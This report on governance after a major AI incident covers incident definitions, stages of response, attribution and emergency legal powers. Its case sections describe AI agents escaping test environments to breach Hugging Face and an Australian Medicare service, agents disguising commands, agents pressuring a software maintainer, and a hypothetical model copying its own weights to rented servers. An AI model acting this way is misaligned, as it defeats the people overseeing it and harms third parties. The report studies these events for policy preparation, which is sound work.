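# After a major AI incident: how governments and firms might move from emergency measures to a negotiated settlement

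## What a major AI incident would be, and the stages that could follow

A major AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes mass casualties, a very large economic loss or a lasting loss of control over the system, suddenly and visibly enough to force governments to act. No publicly known event had been that severe by early November 2026. People who work on AI policy have begun to ask what governments and AI companies would do in the first days after such an incident, which of those steps would last, and whether rival states would eventually negotiate limits on a technology they are competing to build.

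In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a program that acts over a network with little human supervision) gets into the software that balances electricity supply in four neighbouring countries, and the power stays off for a week. Hospitals run short of generator fuel, water pumps stop, card payments fail, and a few hundred people die. On the first morning, nobody in the four capitals knows whether this is an attack or a fault. Ministers want to know which model the agent runs on, which company built it, who started it, and whether other copies are still active. They have to decide whether to order the developer to switch the model off everywhere, including in hospitals and banks abroad that rely on it and had no part in the failure. Some may find they have no legal power to give that order. If the developer is in a rival country, its government may refuse to help, or may suspect that the accusation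 is a pretext for weakening its industry. Once power returns, someone has to decide which of the week's orders stay in force.

### Where the line falls

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary for such events. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) contains draft definitions for three levels of actual harm, which are an AI incident, a serious AI incident and an AI disaster. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the record of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, summarises an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, or damage to property or the environment. An AI hazard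 is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to a summary by the British trade association techUK. In the blackout case, the hazard is the agent's access to the grid software before anything goes wrong.

That lowest level is broad enough to cover both a chatbot whose bad advice injures one person and a week-long blackout. The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which according to The Future Society requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The blackout qualifies because people died. If no one had died, its status would be debatable, because a disruption that ends after a week is not clearly irreversible.

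On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented proposals from the company's June policy framework, but did not vouch for each figure. That framework (Anthropic, 2026) referred only to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommended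 a definition in line with SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Stanciuc also reported that the draft's thresholds mirror California's AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists SB 53 alongside other state measures, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The list of qualifying causes matters more than the figures. If the agent in the blackout simply miscalculated, and was not attacking anything or escaping from anyone, the draft would give the government no ground for blocking the model, even if a few hundred deaths far exceeded the threshold of 50. Other proposals in Congress use different criteria. The competing FRONTIER Act depends on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reported. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes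 a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that lists kinds of event, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

Some academic definitions set a far higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread harm, "such as several million fatalities", or severe disruption of the global order. That death toll is tens of thousands of times the American figure, and neither number helps much in predicting when governments would have to act. In a typical year, many storms in the United States each cause more than $1 billion in damage, and officials handle them through routine relief. Sixty deaths in one city on one afternoon, with an AI system plainly at fault, would probably shake a government more than a thousand deaths scattered over a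 year. The definition at the head of this section therefore includes suddenness and visibility but no number.

This definition excludes some serious harms, though. The experts in London disagreed over whether an incident must be a discrete event or could include diffuse harm such as rapid job losses from automation, and Chin treats the gradual loss of control over AI as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Neither would count here, because there is no single day on which everyone notices it. A society could therefore suffer very badly from AI without a major AI incident, and then nothing would set off the stages below.

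### Three routes to an incident, and why the route matters

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) sort possible AI crises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure. Their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, takes these categories from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

Malicious use means using an AI system to do harm deliberately. The standard example is a small group that engineers and releases a pathogen with a model's assistance. Chin divides this route into a hazard (a model with the relevant biological knowledge), an event (the release) and a consequence (mass injury and death), and each leads directly to the next.

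A malfunction is an incident in which nobody intends harm. An AI system does the wrong thing because its reasoning is unreliable or its objective is badly specified, and it does so in a setting where mistakes spread. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a version of the blackout case without an attacker, in which failures in AI-controlled energy grids cascade until they paralyse whole countries.

Systemic failure comes from how a society has organized its use of AI. If banks, hospitals and food distributors all depend on a handful of model providers, they all stop working when those providers fail at the same time. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents," in which minor failures in a complex and tightly coupled system can combine into a catastrophe even though each component appears to work as intended.

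The same week-long blackout would play out differently depending on its cause. If a criminal group did it, most of the anger would be directed at the group and any state that sheltered it, police and intelligence services would lead the response, and the developer could present itself as another victim. If the software malfunctioned, the developer and the grid operators would be the obvious suspects, and each could blame the other. The Future Society's experts expected this. Developers know how a model behaves and deployers see what it does in use, but confidentiality clauses typically keep each from seeing the other's data, so nobody can trace whether the fault lay in the original model, in later training or in how the model was connected to other software. An energy regulator would probably take charge, with help from whatever AI body the country has. That help may be limited because, again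 according to the London group, governments set up their AI safety institutes to give technical support without enforcement powers, and the regulators who have those powers lack the technical skill.

A systemic failure is the most awkward kind of incident for a government to handle. The victims are customers of many companies in many countries, and no single ministry is responsible for society's dependence on three or four suppliers. Courts would struggle too, because most legal systems require a claimant to prove that a particular party was negligent, and it may be that no one was careless.

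The route probably also shapes what rivals can agree on afterwards. Terrorists with a pathogen are a common enemy of Washington and Beijing. A malfunction in one side's flagship model embarrasses that side and tempts the other to exploit it. If investigators trace an attack to a government, one of the negotiating parties stands accused. This is conjecture, since no AI case has tested it. The routes can also combine. Wilkinson and colleagues expect crises to cascade, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic or an infrastructure breakdown gives attackers an opening. The first official account of what kind of event it was may well be wrong.

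### The stages

What follows a major incident divides roughly into six stages.

1. **Event.** The harm occurs. If it makes a larger future danger believable without itself being globally catastrophic, it is a *warning shot*.
2. **Recognition.** Officials and the public learn what happened and that an AI system was involved. The work of establishing which system, developer, user or state caused it is *attribution*. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time.
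3. **Emergency measures.** Governments use exceptional powers, or firms act on their own, to take temporary steps such as suspending access to a model or halting the training of new ones. A precedent on a small scale exists: CNA reported that Washington forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.
4. **Lasting rules.** Legislators and regulators replace the temporary steps with permanent ones, or let them lapse. Large changes tend to pass in a *policy window*, the limited period in which attention, a ready proposal and political support coincide. The people who prepare a proposal in advance and push it when the window opens are *policy entrepreneurs*.
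5. **Bargaining among rivals.** States that compete in AI discuss whether to accept limits together, since each fears that restraint at home will hand the lead to the other.
6. **Settlement or breakdown.** The talks may produce a *stability regime*, a lasting set of limits, reporting duties and checks that rival states or firms have agreed and have reason to keep. It needs *verification*, the means by which each party checks on the others, and it has to guard against *breakout*, a party's move from compliance to a prohibited capability before the others can respond.

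Real events will not follow this order exactly. Two presidents might speak on the first night, long before anyone has established who or what caused the incident, so that bargaining overlaps with the emergency. The sequence can also stall at any point. For example, once electricity is restored, attention may move elsewhere and the draft law may never leave committee. The sequence can even reverse. New forensic evidence may clear the company everyone had blamed and reopen the question of what happened, or a treaty may collapse and its parties may return to emergency orders.

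Negotiated stability is one of several outcomes that could follow the shock. A country could write strict rules at home while its rival races ahead. A government could keep its emergency powers indefinitely, or use them to take over its AI companies and speed up their work. Very little could change. Wilkinson and colleagues, who are hopeful about what a crisis might make possible, concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance", though they often produced governance of some kind. They also think that a crisis creates only a narrow opening, which favours whoever already has institutions and draft agreements ready.

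A warning shot need not be a focusing event, and a policy window can open without one. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the software platform Hugging Face, and many people took this as a sign of worse to come. The public outcry over that year's agent incidents came only weeks later, when details reached parliaments, prosecutors and the media, according to the Ukrainian news site inshe.tv. By October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the window for AI policy felt "wide open" after a summer of such incidents, and he worried that a weak law might close it. If he was right, a series of smaller incidents can help open a policy window, as people usually expect a single disaster to do, but can also lead to a weak law that uses up the opportunity.

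### What evidence there is

The incidents of 2026 are the only direct evidence of how governments and companies react when AI agents get out of control, and all were small. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists test models that escaped their enclosures to probe outside networks, coding agents that carried out unauthorised destructive commands on live data, and criminals' use of AI for autonomous espionage. It notes that none caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in destruction. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reached the same conclusion on 5 November from incident reports recently disclosed by leading laboratories. These cases offer some evidence about how incidents are recognised, how companies first react and what regulators do early on, but not about how a cabinet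 would behave with hundreds of people dead and the power still off.

Evidence about the later stages comes mainly from history. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which spurred agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. The first two cases show that a crisis can lead to a negotiated settlement. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people tend to remember the disasters that led to famous treaties, and a fair count would have to include those that produced no agreement. AI models also differ from reactors and banks in that anyone who has a model's files can copy it.

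Theory, mostly from political science and the study of bargaining, explains why an opportunity for policy change opens or why a rival might keep its word, but not how likely either is. Forecasters do estimate probabilities, though nobody can check how well they predict what follows a major AI incident, since none has yet occurred.

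## How an event is recognised, explained and blamed

Harm from an AI system becomes a political shock only if five other things happen. First, someone has to notice that an AI system was involved (detection) and tell people outside the organisation (disclosure). Investigators have to establish whose system it was and why it acted as it did (attribution). Politicians, companies and journalists have to explain what the event means (framing), and enough people have to care for long enough that a minister cannot safely ignore it (public attention).

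Everyone would notice a week-long blackout, but engineers could well miss the AI's role in it, because a bad command in a control log looks much like a human mistake. Less visible events can go unnoticed altogether. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, cites Anthropic's admission that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, which nobody caught for 72 days.

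Whoever notices an incident may keep quiet about it. The developer often knows the most and has the most to lose, and few laws require it to report. As of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

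Attribution fails if the logs are missing or implicate several parties. The way officials describe an event can also divert attention from the AI model. If ministers call a blackout a cyberattack, the intelligence services take over and questions about the model can be put off. If they call it an equipment fault, investigators may never consider the model. An event may also get little attention because there is an election the same week, or because the public has already heard several similar stories in recent months.

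### Birkland's focusing events

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the standard definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). One condition is that the harm, or the threat of worse to come, is concentrated on a place or a community of interest. Because the public learns of the event as soon as policymakers do, officials and industry lose their usual head start in preparing an explanation. Groups that want change then get a hearing they could not have arranged themselves.

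Birkland studied four kinds of event in the United States: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents. He measured agenda change, meaning how much attention an issue received and which aspects people discussed. He did not measure whether anyone became safer. His main evidence was newspaper coverage and congressional hearings, including who testified and what they talked about.

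Oil spills had the clearest effect on the agenda of Congress. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on who should pay for spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Environmental groups were already organised, and television showed oiled birds every night. Earthquakes brought a steadier and more technical response, because seismologists and engineers used each one to press for research and better building standards. Hurricanes struck far more often but changed the agenda much less. Congress discussed relief money and moved on, and no comparable body of experts pushed for prevention.

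In the nuclear case, the dispute was largely about the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody outright, so people argued about what it revealed. Opponents stressed how close the plant had come to disaster, while the industry pointed out that the containment had held.

In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland found that officials sometimes learn from such events, but that interest often fades before anyone acts, and people forget lessons between one disaster and the next.

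AI in 2026 looks more like nuclear power than like hurricanes, because safety campaigners and industry lobbyists are both organised and disagree about what a small failure proves. The comparison has limits. Birkland's cases come from one country, and mostly from a time when a few newspapers and networks gave everyone the same account of events. His results also concern attention, which is at most the start of what John Kingdon called a policy window.

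### Why AI incidents are hard to attribute

Suppose engineers have traced the blackout to an AI agent. The model may have behaved badly by itself. The grid operator may have given it access it should not have had. An outsider may have hidden instructions in a document the agent read. Or two agents from different companies, each working as designed, may have reacted to each other until the grid failed. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each puts the blame on a different party.

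The evidence is also worse than in most accident investigations, where an engineer can test a suspect part and watch it fail again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, said investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI incident because the systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) adds that nobody can observe the reasons behind a system's decision. It warns that an organisation which cannot tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than it needs to. In a blackout, that could mean disconnecting hospitals from a model unrelated to the fault.

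Reporting rules can make this harder by assuming a simple cause. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the European Commission's draft guidance on this reporting assumed one system and one occurrence. The paper gives three counterexamples. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. In Germany, fuel-pricing algorithms pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-linked group split its work into tasks that each looked harmless, so no single task would clearly have been reportable.

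The trading crash is their strongest case, because it caused a great deal of damage and had no obvious culprit. Still, a rule that names one responsible party has a practical advantage, because somebody has to file the report. If five companies share the duty, each can wait for the others. As a partial answer, Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose letting users, researchers and whistleblowers report as well, which the draft gave them no structured way to do.

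### The Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case so far is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced. During the test, agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI saw early signs of trouble but did not stop the tests. Models under evaluation had reached the web by 26 May, and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Hugging Face detected the later break-in itself, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Its security team contained the activity and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, but did not know which model was behind the agent, according to Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach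 caused by one of its models* (2026). Its investigators had asked proprietary AI models for help, but safety guardrails blocked the requests, so they used a Chinese model for the forensic work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke around 20 July, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the break-in to its own models, ten days after it began and five days after Hugging Face's announcement. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI. Attribution was easy in this case because the company responsible had the logs, checked them and admitted responsibility. In the blackout case, the developer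 might be in a rival country and do none of this.

Working out why it happened took longer, and the explanation changed. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had tried to get the answers to their test. Outside reviewers concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI first described one of the models as "an even more capable pre-release model", then added a week later that it was an internal research prototype never meant for release. Dubach follows these edits in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and does not see them as a failure, as long as each correction is dated. That is fair to the investigators, but a minister who has to decide on the third day has only the first version to work from.

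On 26 August, OpenAI published its full account, which ran to 37 pages, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs, which ran to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor carried out the outside review. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The reviewers also found that agents disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated.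 The disguises were small in scale, but they show that investigators cannot rely on an agent's own record without checking it.

OpenAI had asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only, so the review did not cover the May warnings or when the company knew.

Politicians took up that question. Other AI executives had been demanding more details since July, as Fortune reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation on 9 September, fifty days after OpenAI's admission and two weeks after the reports. He cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The next day the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. In the same week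 Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI". Lawmakers seemed to be responding not only to the attack but also to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that Tuesday with a public warning about both companies, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, although it still reached the Senate. News of it came out in instalments over six weeks, OpenAI had time to prepare its account, and the direct victim was a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of.

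Interpretations of the incident conflicted from the start. OpenAI presented its first disclosure as a partnership with Hugging Face and stressed that defenders need access to capable models. In the same post, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the incident proved his company's long-held belief that AI safety depends on openness. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct reckless. By late August, CyberScoop reported, OpenAI was describing the incident as a failure of alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. Few of these people seem to have changed their minds about policy because of the attack.

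### The Medicare portal

In a second case that summer, OpenAI agents got into a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without Australia noticing. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar counts 84 days between the breach and the notification, which would put the access at around 18 June. On that count, neither side knew about the breach for at least six weeks. OpenAI then knew about it for between ten and forty days before telling Australia.

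*AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*, an editorial in The Indian Express, says the immediate damage was apparently limited and expresses more concern that the Australian and US governments had not detected the agents themselves. Hugging Face had security staff watching for intruders, and it went public three days after the attack ended. The order of steps was different in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could attribute the access as soon as it found it and then choose whether to tell anyone else. Had the company said nothing, Australians might never have known there was an incident.

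By TechRadar's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The Mitiga co-founder puts the true number at more than 80. That is his own tally, and he works for a security company, but every disclosure so far has come from a developer or evaluator who chose to look, or from a victim who noticed, so both figures leave out undetected cases.

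### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. The document introduces the term "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov explained in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* that SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

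A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A "near-miss" falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* identifies "uninstructed" as the important word. If an attacker slips instructions to the agent or has planted a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident.

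This makes sense for engineers, because an agent that departs from its task needs a different repair from one that a criminal has hijacked. But it is awkward in an emergency. Officials in the blackout case could not say whether they had a control incident until they had finished the attribution, which might take weeks. TechRadar also objects that the document addresses organisations that train or test agents but leaves out the companies and agencies whose systems the agents enter.

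A British example shows the value of near misses. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that investigators found no resulting harm, and warns against reading the figures as a failure rate for ordinary products. AISI published the episode on 4 August and had described extra layers of isolation and monitoring by 1 October. Other testers could then fix the same weakness before having a similar incident themselves.

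Definitions differ on what to call those ten runs. Under the OECD's scheme they are hazards, because nobody came to harm. Wei and Heim would count them as near misses. At least some are probably full control incidents under the American definition, which does not require harm. Adding up national totals would therefore combine counts of different things. For this reason, Eurasia Review argues for a short common record that countries could share without having identical laws. It would list the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how it was contained and whom it affected. The piece concedes that this costs money, and that publishing too much detail would help attackers.

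Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems meant for learning rarely also assign blame, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Their model for learning is American aviation, where pilots and others report errors to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. A separate system could handle accountability.

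The Hugging Face case illustrates the conflict between accountability and voluntary disclosure. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs in May. Two weeks later Hawley accused the company of having known about rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. He had good reason to raise the issue, and the public has an interest in knowing the answer. But lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed that OpenAI's openness exposed it to this accusation, and a purely voluntary scheme depends on those lawyers approving similar disclosures.

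### Whether warning shots still work

The argument for warning shots is that people can know about a danger for years but not act until they see someone hurt. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI employee had told TIME that models had escaped their test environments before. Those earlier escapes led to patches, while the one that hit another company led to an FBI call, an outside review and questions from senators of both parties. Politicians could ask about a named victim, which a laboratory result had not given them. Another employee wrote on X that he hoped OpenAI would use "the rare gift of a warning shot" to do better.

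But some of what looks like a response to the attack began before it. NIST held its incident management workshop on 14 May, about two months earlier, so the attack alone does not explain the October practices.

Sceptics think a warning shot works only if the public accepts the same account of it, and that the public may no longer be willing to. The company at fault holds the logs and writes the first account. Hawley has already complained that OpenAI redacted important details and that the reviewers could not question the model behind 95% of the attack activity. People who distrust the company will suspect it is hiding something worse, while those who distrust the safety campaigners can say that this was a test with the safeguards off and that nobody died. Even a high death toll does not guarantee agreement, since the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed after millions of deaths.

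A warning that people believe can also lead them to compete harder rather than accept limits. The Soviet satellite Sputnik convinced Americans in 1957 that they were falling behind, and they responded by spending more on science and missiles. An incident that Washington traced to a Chinese model might persuade Congress that American companies need fewer restrictions.

The events of 2026 fit neither view perfectly. Despite rival narratives, Republicans and Democrats both treated the Hugging Face attack as serious, but they did not agree on a remedy. One senator demanded documents, another wanted access for federal agencies and a third proposed a ban. Congress has a poor record of resolving such disagreements. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little followed, Business Standard noted. In a major incident, the deaths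 would be hard to deny, so the dispute would more likely be about who or what caused them. It would begin while officials were still deciding what to switch off.

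## What governments could do in the first hours and weeks

Governments can act quickly against an AI company on their own territory. In June 2026, one letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users worldwide within hours. That worked because the company obeyed and the models ran on servers it could control. If a model has already left its developer's servers, there may be nobody who can carry out such an order. The powers officials would use also come mostly from laws about exports, power grids and floods.

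### A model that copies itself

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a government's readiness with a hypothetical case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud servers. The questions are who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The paper does not describe how the incident would unfold, so the timeline here is invented.

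At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, a model under test at an American laboratory uploads its own weights to servers it has rented with stolen card details from two hosting companies, one in Virginia and one abroad. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy.

The laboratory has the best chance of noticing the weights leaving, because the file is very large and someone may be monitoring outgoing traffic. The hosting companies see only a new customer, and government agencies see nothing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance for most kinds of AI incident and calls it "detection asymmetry".

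At eight, an engineer discovers that a model's weights have been transferred out of the laboratory. For some hours, the laboratory cannot tell whether an outsider stole them or the model sent them. It may not have to report the transfer yet. Under California's SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it, escaped weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if they lead to death, injury or property damage. Another clause, which does not require any harm, might still apply because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

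The laboratory calls Washington at noon, but it is not obvious which agency it should call. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, probably understands the model best. The FBI investigates computer crime, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of Commerce, can restrict what companies send abroad. Each has a reasonable claim to part of the problem, and they could spend the afternoon settling who is in charge. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three colleagues, examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to a model escaping control, foreign theft of a model's weights, and users getting round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons, though there were no real cases of escaped agents to learn from.

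The quickest remedy on Saturday evening is for the company in Virginia to freeze the account for breach of its terms of service, which requires no government power. The foreign company may not answer until Monday, and by then the copy may have rented more servers under other names. Even after both companies close the accounts, nobody can prove that no copy is left.

### What governments would be missing

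Most governments prepare for disasters by ranking them by likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what is coming. Even a correct prediction can lead to the wrong preparations. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government had not planned for a virus that people spread without symptoms.

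Capability-based planning, which the paper borrows from defence and homeland security, starts from what a government must be able to do. The researchers collected nearly thirty scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that worried them most, they varied three binary features within each class. For loss of control, these were whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself.

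They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each scenario, a rater judges whether the capability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effect and side effects.

The team did the ratings itself and has so far covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The share of pairings of capability and scenario that called for something a government could not improvise was highest for loss of control, at 62%, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so one missing capability could defeat the whole response.

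The team also ranked the capabilities under several rules a government might use to set priorities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly all of them. But when only decisive effects counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%. In the Saturday case, a good crisis committee would help, but someone would still have to find the servers and disconnect them.

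The percentages are educated guesses about mostly unused powers, and Mengesha and colleagues treat them as tentative. Two of their recommendations do not depend on the numbers. Governments could name a lead agency for each type of crisis now, and check whether they have working contacts at laboratories, hosting companies and allied regulators. Both steps would take few resources. Governments built networks of contacts like these during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, when they had little time.

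### Six measures and their weaknesses

American officials could choose from roughly six measures. The speeds and costs below are rough judgements, except those for suspending a model, which the US government has tried.

| Measure | Likely US legal basis | Speed | Cost of a false alarm | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | The Stored Communications Act lets investigators make a provider keep records for 90 days while they seek a court order | Hours | Very low | A foreign host ignores the request |
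| Suspend a model | An export-control letter to the developer | Hours | High: every customer loses the service | It does not touch escaped copies or weights that people have already downloaded |
| Halt training | No statute plainly covers it, so the developer's consent is the likeliest route | A day with consent, much longer without | High for the developer, low for the public | Training continues secretly or abroad |
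| Cut off cloud access | The host's own terms of service, or a court warrant | Minutes to days | Low for one account, high for a whole data centre | Copies survive on foreign or private hardware |
| Isolate infrastructure | The Federal Power Act allows emergency orders to grid operators for up to 15 days at a time | Hours, if operators have practised | Very high: the cure may itself cause an outage | Nobody has a full list of connections |
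| Warn other states | None needed | Minutes | Embarrassment, and perhaps panic | The other state does not believe it, or exploits it |

Some of these measures conflict with each other. Switching off a rented server stops the copy of the model running on it but erases the server's working memory, which may be the best evidence of what the model was doing. Disconnecting the server from the network while leaving it running preserves that memory, but the host has to know to do this.

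In 2021 a federal court issued a warrant letting the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States without first asking their owners. The same method might work for deleting copies of a model from American machines, though not from those abroad.

The grid power may not cover a model that interferes with the grid without human instruction. Apart from natural events and physical attacks, the power covers a "malicious act" using electronic communication, so government lawyers may have to argue about whether software can act maliciously.

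Export controls could also halt training by accident. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and American laboratories employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights could lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem. Those locked out might include the people tracing the copy on the Saturday in question.

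### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June to deny both models to every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on a copy of it (carried in News Times, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026)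 that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim.

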